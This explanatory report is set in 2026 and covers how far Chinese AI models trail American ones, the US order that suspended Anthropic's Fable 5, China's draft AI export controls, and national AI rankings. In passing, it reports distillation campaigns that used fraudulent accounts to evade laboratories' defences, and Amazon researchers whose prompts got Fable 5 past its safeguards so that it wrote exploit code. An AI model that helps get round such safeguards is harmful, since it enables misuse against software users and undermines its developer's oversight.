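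## Testing how far Chinese models trail the American frontier

China's shortage of chips suggests that its laboratories should trail American ones, and tests of finished models measure the gap. Estimates published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months, mostly because they use different tests and different rules for counting time.

Two Moonshot models appear in most of the recent comparisons. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October.

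### Turning scores into months

A lag in months compares two dates:

lag = date the first Chinese (or open-weight) model reached a score − date the first frontier model reached it

Raschka applies this to open-weight models, using a long-running index from Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The first proprietary model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days only because time had passed.

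The lag also depends on which date counts as a model's release. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. If the October launch counts as the release, the lag is 52 days, which is the better figure for China's national capability.

Raschka puts K3 at 95 days behind when its weights came out. Ninety-five days before 27 July, the date Moonshot had set for the weights, was 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. K3.1 Pro's weights followed 100 days after K3's. If no other open model passed K3 in the meantime, the lag had grown to 195 days by then and averaged 145 days, or nearly five months, over the period. Measuring the lag on release days therefore makes the gap look smaller than it usually is.

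Epoch AI measured the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. For each day, it took the best open-weight model on its capabilities index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and looked up when the closed frontier had last been at that level. The average lag was four months, and the average gap in scores was 8 points.

That calculation also needs a rule for near-ties. Epoch AI's scores for some models in the 2026 comparison show why:

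| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first of these American models to score above K2.6, which makes the lag 153 days. But the scores are estimates, and a two-point difference could be due to chance. If Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 count as ties, the first clearly better model is GPT-5.3 Codex and the lag falls to 74 days. For its four-month average, Epoch AI counts a closed model as better only if the difference is statistically significant. Without that requirement, the average would be six months.

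In a separate comparison that treats scores within one point as equal, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. For nearly the same period, it had found that open models trailed closed ones by only three months. The tie rules explain part of the difference. The rest is probably due in part to the best open models of 2023 and early 2024 being American or French, which put open models as a group closer to the frontier than Chinese ones.

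### Five lags for one model

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026, and several groups have tested it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs the US government's evaluations. CAISI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI).

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, at the level of GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek reported, it looked about as good as two-month-old models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and found a gap of 2.2 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking ability and gives two results for V4 Pro, one from short tasks and one from a simulated attack on a company network.

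| Tests | Comparable model | V4 Pro's lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, nine tests in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

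CAISI's method comes from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. Each of the five fields (hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) gets equal weight. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro had 800 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

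The individual scores show where the eight months come from:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
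| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 or close to it on the last three tests and far behind on the first three. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are also unpublished. A laboratory can train toward a public test, deliberately or by using data that resembles it, which raises the model's score without making it much better at other work. Epoch AI observes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and thinks more aggressive tuning to public tests is a plausible cause.

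Another explanation is that the public mathematics test is too easy to separate strong models, since all three score above 90%. That doesn't explain FrontierScience, on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, so the private tests probably measure something the public ones miss. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly. Eight months is therefore a better estimate of V4 Pro's overall lag than two, though a different set of private tests could easily change that estimate by a month or more.

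The newest CAISI evaluation of a Chinese model, done with AISI in July 2026, is narrower and covers K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, although K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

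A week earlier, K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 was first in one field and well behind in another, so any single estimate of its lag depends on how much weight each field gets. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, K3 beat Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

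### Whether the gap is closing

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which South Korea's ministry used in its contest, has nine tests covering areas including coding, science questions and long tasks with tools. In July, K3 ranked third on the index, behind Fable 5 and Sol. Judging by Raschka's dates, Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, so K3 was about five weeks behind on this index. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as writing that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. The article's headline puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

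On 1 September, the best open model was only three points behind the leader. By mid-September, K3 had fallen to ninth as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

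Part of that change comes from the index, because Artificial Analysis replaced some of its tests in the autumn and Chinese models did worse on the new ones, which include a measure of how often a model makes things up. The gaps of three and 18 points are therefore not comparable. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index, which uses the same family of statistical methods as CAISI. Raschka's calculation uses this index, on which K3 was about three months behind rather than five weeks.

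Over a longer period the gap has narrowed. In yaroslavvb's figures, it fell from a peak of 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, to 3.4 months, for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI found that open models trailed on hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's average, however, grew from three months to four.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has the most optimistic trend. It uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. The lag means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

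2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months:

(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ÷ (1 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ÷ 5.5) = 10.7

Such forecasts have a poor record. Dborin, in *Prediction*, measured the gap on Artificial Analysis's index and forecast that a frontier-level open model would arrive on 3 December 2026, but Raschka found open models 93 days behind on that date. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, as Tom's Hardware notes in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla's two doubling times are based on only a few models, and a slightly slower pace for open ones would put the meeting point years away.

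### The best open model and the best model

Arena, the evaluator that ranked K3 first in front-end coding, also runs a general ranking of chatbots. Its users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into ratings. A Chinese model became the top-rated open-weight model on Arena in December 2024, the month DeepSeek released V3. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of key open-weight models, in which ten of the 11 releases from then to August 2026 are Chinese. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

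The best models overall on Arena were still American on this date, though people sometimes take it as the point when China passed the United States in AI. According to the investor Tunguz, the best open and closed models were close for nearly a year after DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and then the closed ones pulled ahead again. FutureSearch (2026) notes that in mid-2026, before K3, Fable 5 led with 1,507 points and the top open-weight model, GLM-5.1, was about 27th with 1,471. On the usual rating scale, a 36-point lead means that users prefer the leader in about 55% of direct comparisons, so the difference in a typical chat is small. Voters also tend to ask questions that many models answer well.

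On 3 December 2026, the United States led China by 93 days among all models but trailed it by 84 days among open models. These gaps follow from Raschka's estimates, which put China's K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, the best open American model, 177 days behind.

The two rankings differ because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the strongest American ones are closed. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.2 tomorrow, the United States would have the best open model without being any better at training models. The ranking of open models matters to a company or ministry that wants to run its own copy, but it is a poor measure of which country can train the strongest model.

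Even those users may be unable to run the best open model. K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for running it lists at least 64 chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6 on Artificial Analysis's index in September, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 40. They were 10 and 23 points below the top score, so an office with one server was much further behind the frontier than the four-month figure suggests.

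### How much ability came from American models

Distillation is training a model on another model's answers, which gives it some of that model's ability. It is common and often legitimate. The dispute is about companies that distill models against the owner's terms, often using false accounts.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published accounts of such campaigns in 2026, which Toner (2026) cited in Senate testimony. In February OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract abilities from its models, according to Mahmood's written testimony. Just Security reports that the campaigns disclosed that month relied on fraudulent accounts and ways of evading the laboratories' defences.

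On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, according to Paganini's *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation, Tom's Hardware reports.

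The agencies' figure of 10 billion copied tokens would be less than a tenth of one percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3, so copied answers can't have supplied much of the pre-training. Post-training uses far less text. The Allen Institute used 45 billion tokens for all of Olmo 3's post-training, so a few billion tokens of well-chosen answers from Claude or GPT could make up a sizeable part of a model's post-training data.

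This fits Zvi's view in *On Kimi K3* that distillation is "clearly part of the story" of K3 but nowhere near all of it. Zvi estimates that K3 is at least four months behind the closed frontier, and more likely six, and that its post-training is closer to the frontier than its pre-training. Zvi suspects that much of the distilled material came from Fable 5, which had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot released K3 and so could have helped only with the last stage of training. K3's size explains many of its gains, and Moonshot had to pay for that scale itself.

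The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weak hacking scores. American companies block most requests for attack code in the public versions of their models, and CAISI and AISI had to switch these safeguards off before testing. Anyone copying from the public versions would learn little about hacking. But K3.1 Pro did far better on hacking only three months later, so Moonshot either worked out how to train this ability or found another source for it.

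A high score therefore shows that a country's laboratories can produce a model of that strength under present conditions, which include access to American models. It does not show whether they could do so without that access, but events may soon provide some evidence. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and American laboratories now hide more of their models' reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to grow to as much as nine months if these measures work. However, the United States also tightened its rules this autumn on renting chips in other Asian countries to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed models for lack of chips. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effect of the measures against distillation from that of limited access to chips.

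### What a public test can't reach

All these lags are between publicly available models, and laboratories often have better ones. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) noted that the July ranking that put K3 third left out Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model that the company had not released publicly. Epoch AI and Raschka both list the exclusion of unreleased models as a limit of their estimates.

Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, so the size of the error depends on which side holds its models back longer:

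lag between laboratories = public lag + time the American model was held back − time the Chinese model was held back

Suppose Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 two months before it released the model, and Moonshot had finished K3.1 Pro three weeks before its launch on 23 October. The public lag of 52 days would then hide a real one of about 91:

52 + 60 − 21 = 91

These holding times are invented, since neither company publishes them. Epoch AI thinks the error makes its estimate of the gap too small, because the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons.

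Test scores for some released models also understate what their makers can do. Moonshot warned that, in its own comparison with K3, Fable 5 may have passed some requests to another model and safeguards may have restricted some of Sol's answers, according to Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI*. These safeguards are outside the model, so an evaluator can turn them off if the company cooperates.

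Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro, deliberately limiting the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). It removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reports. K3 had scored 33% on the same test. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove ordinary safeguards, but nobody can switch this one off, because the model never learned the material. Testing K3.1 Pro therefore gives a score of 81%, although Moonshot has shown that it can build a model that scores 90.5%.

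K3's 33% is close to the 32% that CAISI and AISI measured on ExploitBench, so Moonshot may have used the same test. If it did, K3.1 Pro's reduced score was still higher than the 76.2% that the best American models averaged in July. Moonshot would have closed in three months a gap that the government testers had called significant, then deliberately given up part of the gain.

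## Who can cut off access: the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic's Fable 5 was the strongest model on several public rankings in mid-2026, but for 19 days in June no customer anywhere could use it. The United States government had ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using it.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, particularly against hacking, and anyone could buy access to it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, a letter arrived from the Commerce Department, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter, signed by Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any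 foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

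The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the order could do little to keep this ability from foreigners, who could get it from Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, and the government never publicly described a specific threat. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

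Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The Atlantic Council article criticises the two sides for negotiating these terms privately, which leaves the next company without guidance.

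### When using a model counts as an export

Export controls usually apply to something that leaves the country, such as a machine or a file. A hospital in Leeds that uses Fable 5 sends text and gets text back, but never receives the weights.

The Commerce Department had long treated remote access to software as outside its export control powers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such access is not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department control remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. The letter to Anthropic relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. A customer with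 employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The case was still at an early stage when the controls ended, so whatever its merits, it did not help anyone who needed Fable 5 in June.

OpenAI limited a model without any such order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to what it called "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the government had requested this, and that the company objected to making such an arrangement permanent. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

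The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the two episodes together amount to a licensing system, although an executive order of 2 June had stated that it did not authorise one. The argument is persuasive in practical terms, because a company that has just seen a rival's flagship model withdrawn overnight has a strong reason to agree to a request. It is not known whether OpenAI agreed for that reason.

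The government has not published how it chooses trusted partners. It has also kept its framework for reviewing new models secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework stops American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ministry in an allied country therefore can't tell whether it will get the next American model at launch, weeks later or not at all.

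### What foreign users lost

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, according to the Fortune article *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Another Fortune article, *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026), describes the technology as part of the daily operations of hundreds of thousands of businesses.

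That is true of Claude models in general, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Few hospitals could have rebuilt anything around it in that time, and they could go back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic itself uses when Fable 5's filters block a request. The immediate damage was therefore small, and American customers lost Fable 5 too. An order covering every Claude model would have been far worse, and the department's reasoning about remote access isn't limited to the newest models.

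Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of being cut off seriously "until this weekend", and that Europe had no alternative ready. France's Mistral trails the American laboratories. A European Commission spokesman responded mildly that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Politicians were blunter. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. In August, South Korea's vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that export controls were becoming a reality and made a strong independent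 model more urgent, OhmyNews reports.

Decisions that the withdrawal caused are harder to find. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Nolan reports that it targets €422 billion of investment without settled financing, and that only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European standard. CNAS finds that more countries are training models from scratch because they fear being cut off, but its count of sovereign AI projects stops at the end of June, so nearly all of them began before the withdrawal.

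Business plans seem to have changed less than political speeches. In a survey that Birchall cites, 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, while 43% still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty. Warner says most executives he talks to still put cost and performance first.

### The same order against a downloaded model

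If Beijing had sent Alibaba a letter like Lutnick's in June, Alibaba could have closed its API to foreigners and deleted its Qwen models from the model hubs, but a copy that a ministry was already running on its own servers would have kept working.

| What the producer or its government wants to do | Model behind an API | Weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | Possible the same day | Impossible |
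| Change how it behaves | Possible at any time | Impossible |
| Impose new licence terms | Possible | Only on later releases, in practice |
| Withhold the next version | Possible | Possible |

Anthropic's new filter is an example of the second row. Every Fable 5 customer got it on 1 July, whether they wanted it or not. A producer can't push such a change to a model people have already downloaded, even to repair it. If researchers find a dangerous weakness in an open-weight model, its maker can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from this loss of control and argues that governments can still act, but only at the right chokepoints.

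Restricting a licence is a weaker way to cut off access than switching off a hosted model. Baidu and MiniMax have excluded South Korea from some recent licences, but enforcement depends on courts and on companies wanting to stay within the law. Developers also can't easily apply new restrictions to copies they have already licensed. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses for many of its models, has no clause that lets the developer withdraw it from people who have already accepted it.

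A producer controls access mainly by deciding whether to release its next model's weights. In mid-November 2026 Alibaba released its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without its weights, so the full model is available only through Alibaba. Ding and Anderson report this in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, alongside other Chinese companies' decisions to remove hacking abilities from their models. Beijing's proposed controls may have influenced Alibaba, but it had also withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025, before the controls were proposed, and a closed flagship brings in more money. Most people who build on Qwen use its small models and could not have run a flagship anyway, so they would lose much more if Alibaba stopped publishing the small ones.

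By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed model on 3 December. If nobody published a better open model for a year, the lag would reach 458 days, or about 15 months. A copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would still translate documents and answer customers as well as before, but it would be a poor defence against hackers who had newer models.

The same figures show that withdrawing a model may keep its abilities from others for only a few months. No closed model matched K3.1 Pro's score on the index Raschka uses until Fable 5.1 in September, so K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5. Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November, 145 days after Lutnick's letter. Anyone with enough chips could then download and run a higher-scoring model than the one the letter had kept from foreigners.

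### The hub and the chips

Hugging Face, an American company, can remove a model or block its downloads. It did so in 2022 with GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive forum. The US government could presumably order it to stop hosting Chinese models, which would go further than the House chairmen's proposal to bar those models from federal contract work.

Deleting a popular model from a hub seldom makes it unavailable. The American company Runway took down its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, and other users uploaded the model again. Chinese models are also on ModelScope, a hub outside American control. Users who never kept their own copy are most at risk. Some servers request a model's files from Hugging Face each time they restart, and they could fail once the files are deleted.

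Running open weights takes chips, which come mostly from American designers. A country without enough chips to run a large model such as Kimi K3 has to rent computing power, and the owner of the data centre can then cut off its access. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone "with access to the needed computing power" can use open weights however they like.

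Chips that a country already owns keep working if the supplier stops selling, just as downloaded weights do. A ministry with both could run its model until the machines wore out, but it couldn't expand the service when more people wanted it.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account. For large models, the draft would require a licence to export weights, source code, the network's design or methods for faster training if a model meets any one of three conditions:

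- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the conditions apply to models trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information. ChinaTalk and the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) treat the data rule as a separate item, which would make the controls much broader.

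According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had at least 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The size condition therefore matters most for now, and it will cover more models soon, since Alibaba plans some with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A laboratory could stay under the size limit by building a slightly smaller model, but a good model might still rank in the top ten on some list.

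China's draft export controls exclude technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). K3's weights, which Moonshot published in July, would stay free to use and copy, which Beijing couldn't prevent anyway.

The difficult case is an unreleased model, because its weights are not yet public. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry says it will help open-source development through automatic licences, which are granted once the exporter registers. On paper, open releases could continue, but the company would first have to tell the ministry, which would give officials a chance to object that they don't have now. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption rewards companies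 for publishing large models before the rules become final.

Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights to foreign users as an example. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says it remains unsettled which activities companies must register. The automatic licences are still at the draft stage. Comments closed on 15 November, and lawyers were still describing the draft as a proposal on 3 December.

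China's draft export controls would not restrict access through APIs, websites and apps (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). They would control downloadable weights, which foreign users can run independently, but not hosted access, which Alibaba or Beijing could quickly end. The US Commerce Department did the reverse in June, when it restricted use of a model whose weights had never left Anthropic's control.

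### Whether giving weights away creates leverage

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China is repeating Huawei's telecoms strategy: "Give the weights away, sell the stack around it, own the dependency." The stack includes products such as cloud services and developer tools. On this view, the free model attracts countries, and the leverage comes from what they buy to go with it.

This argument is convincing for a country that runs Qwen on Alibaba's cloud, since Alibaba can cut it off as quickly as Anthropic cut off its customers. It is much weaker for Airbnb, which runs Qwen on servers in the United States and buys nothing from Alibaba. Telecom equipment needs its maker's spare parts and software updates for years, but a model that works today will give the same quality of answers in 2030 on the same machines.

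China also has a new institution for distributing its models. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July. Homeland Security Newswire warns that an institution able to spread a resource "can also meter it". Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* compares WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up to fund projects in developing countries. It notes that a development bank releases money project by project through a complex process, whereas the models are already in users' hands. WAICO therefore has little to withhold from its members except future models and practical help.

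According to CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, WAICO's founding announcement and President Xi Jinping's speech that week stressed openness but did not explicitly commit China to open-source models. Colville, in *AI Under Heaven—01*, thinks Xi's wording was vague enough to let Beijing take frontier models "off the table". Webster notes that people have predicted such a turn since January 2025, but that open releases have continued.

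A threat to stop publishing open models is weaker when another supplier's models are nearly as good. On 3 December the best open American model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed K3.1 Pro by 84 days. If every Chinese laboratory stopped publishing, users would keep K3.1 Pro until an American model passed it, which would happen in late February 2027 if American open models stayed the same distance behind the frontier. After that, users would be about 12 weeks further behind than if the Chinese releases had continued. The delay would matter, especially for security work, but few governments would change their foreign policy to avoid it. The harm would be much greater if American companies also stopped publishing, or if a country had spent years adapting its software to Chinese models. DoorDash expected that replacing one of its Chinese models could take up to six months.

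Beijing gave up control over models once they were published but kept some influence over later ones. That influence is modest for now because there are other suppliers. The June withdrawal gave Washington much more immediate power over users, but it also encouraged them to look elsewhere, as Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school told Nolan.

Washington also has some control over when new Chinese models appear. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has restricted overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already late by then, and one source told Reuters that the rule could delay it into 2027. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from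 about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do, the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on domestic chips, and Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

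## National rankings that separate producers from users

The more a country's people use AI, the more they could lose from an order like the one Anthropic received in June. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, the highest share in the world, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). But in November 2025, when Microsoft ranked countries by the models they make, the UAE had none among the world's 200 best.

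Both figures come from the AI Economy Institute, Microsoft's think tank. The first edition of its report ranked countries by their best model, their data centres and the share of people using AI. Later editions have concentrated on use, so the production figures date from late 2025, while the newest usage figures cover April to June 2026.

### The best model and the data centres

For the first list, Microsoft calculated how many months each country's best model trailed the world's best, which was then OpenAI's GPT-5. Only seven countries had a model in the top 200, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. China was 5.3 months behind the United States, South Korea 5.9, France 7.0, the United Kingdom 7.7, Canada 7.8 and Israel 11.6 (Waters, 2026, *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist*).

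China's lead over South Korea was 0.6 months, which is far too small to show which country was ahead, since different tests of a single DeepSeek model produced lags of two to eight months. The list also gives a country full credit for one strong model, so a country with one good laboratory can look almost as capable as a country with ten.

The second list measures data centres by their electrical capacity, using estimates from the International Energy Agency. The United States had 53.7 gigawatts and China 31.9, together about 86% of the world total. The remainder can be worked out from those figures:

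(53.7 + 31.9) ÷ 0.86 − (53.7 + 31.9) = about 14 gigawatts for every other country combined

The American lead on Microsoft's second list is 1.7 to one, much smaller than the lead of about five to one in the AI clusters that Pilz and colleagues counted. The list measures gigawatts of data-centre capacity, including the data centres that store photographs, stream films and run company payrolls. Pilz and colleagues listed 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in March 2025. If the true number was 5 to 10 times higher, those chips would have needed 6 to 13 gigawatts at Colossus's rate of power use. That is between an eighth and a quarter of the American total, so the list is mostly a ranking of ordinary computing.

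### Who counts as an AI user

The third list gives the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft can't observe that directly for a whole country. It starts from what it can see on Windows computers and scales up, using a formula that Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out:

AI users as a share of population = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

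Unless the user opts out, Windows sends Microsoft anonymised activity records that show visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out that the 90 minutes cover all tracked activity, not just time spent on AI. Someone who uses a computer every day and asks ChatGPT a single question can therefore count as an AI user.

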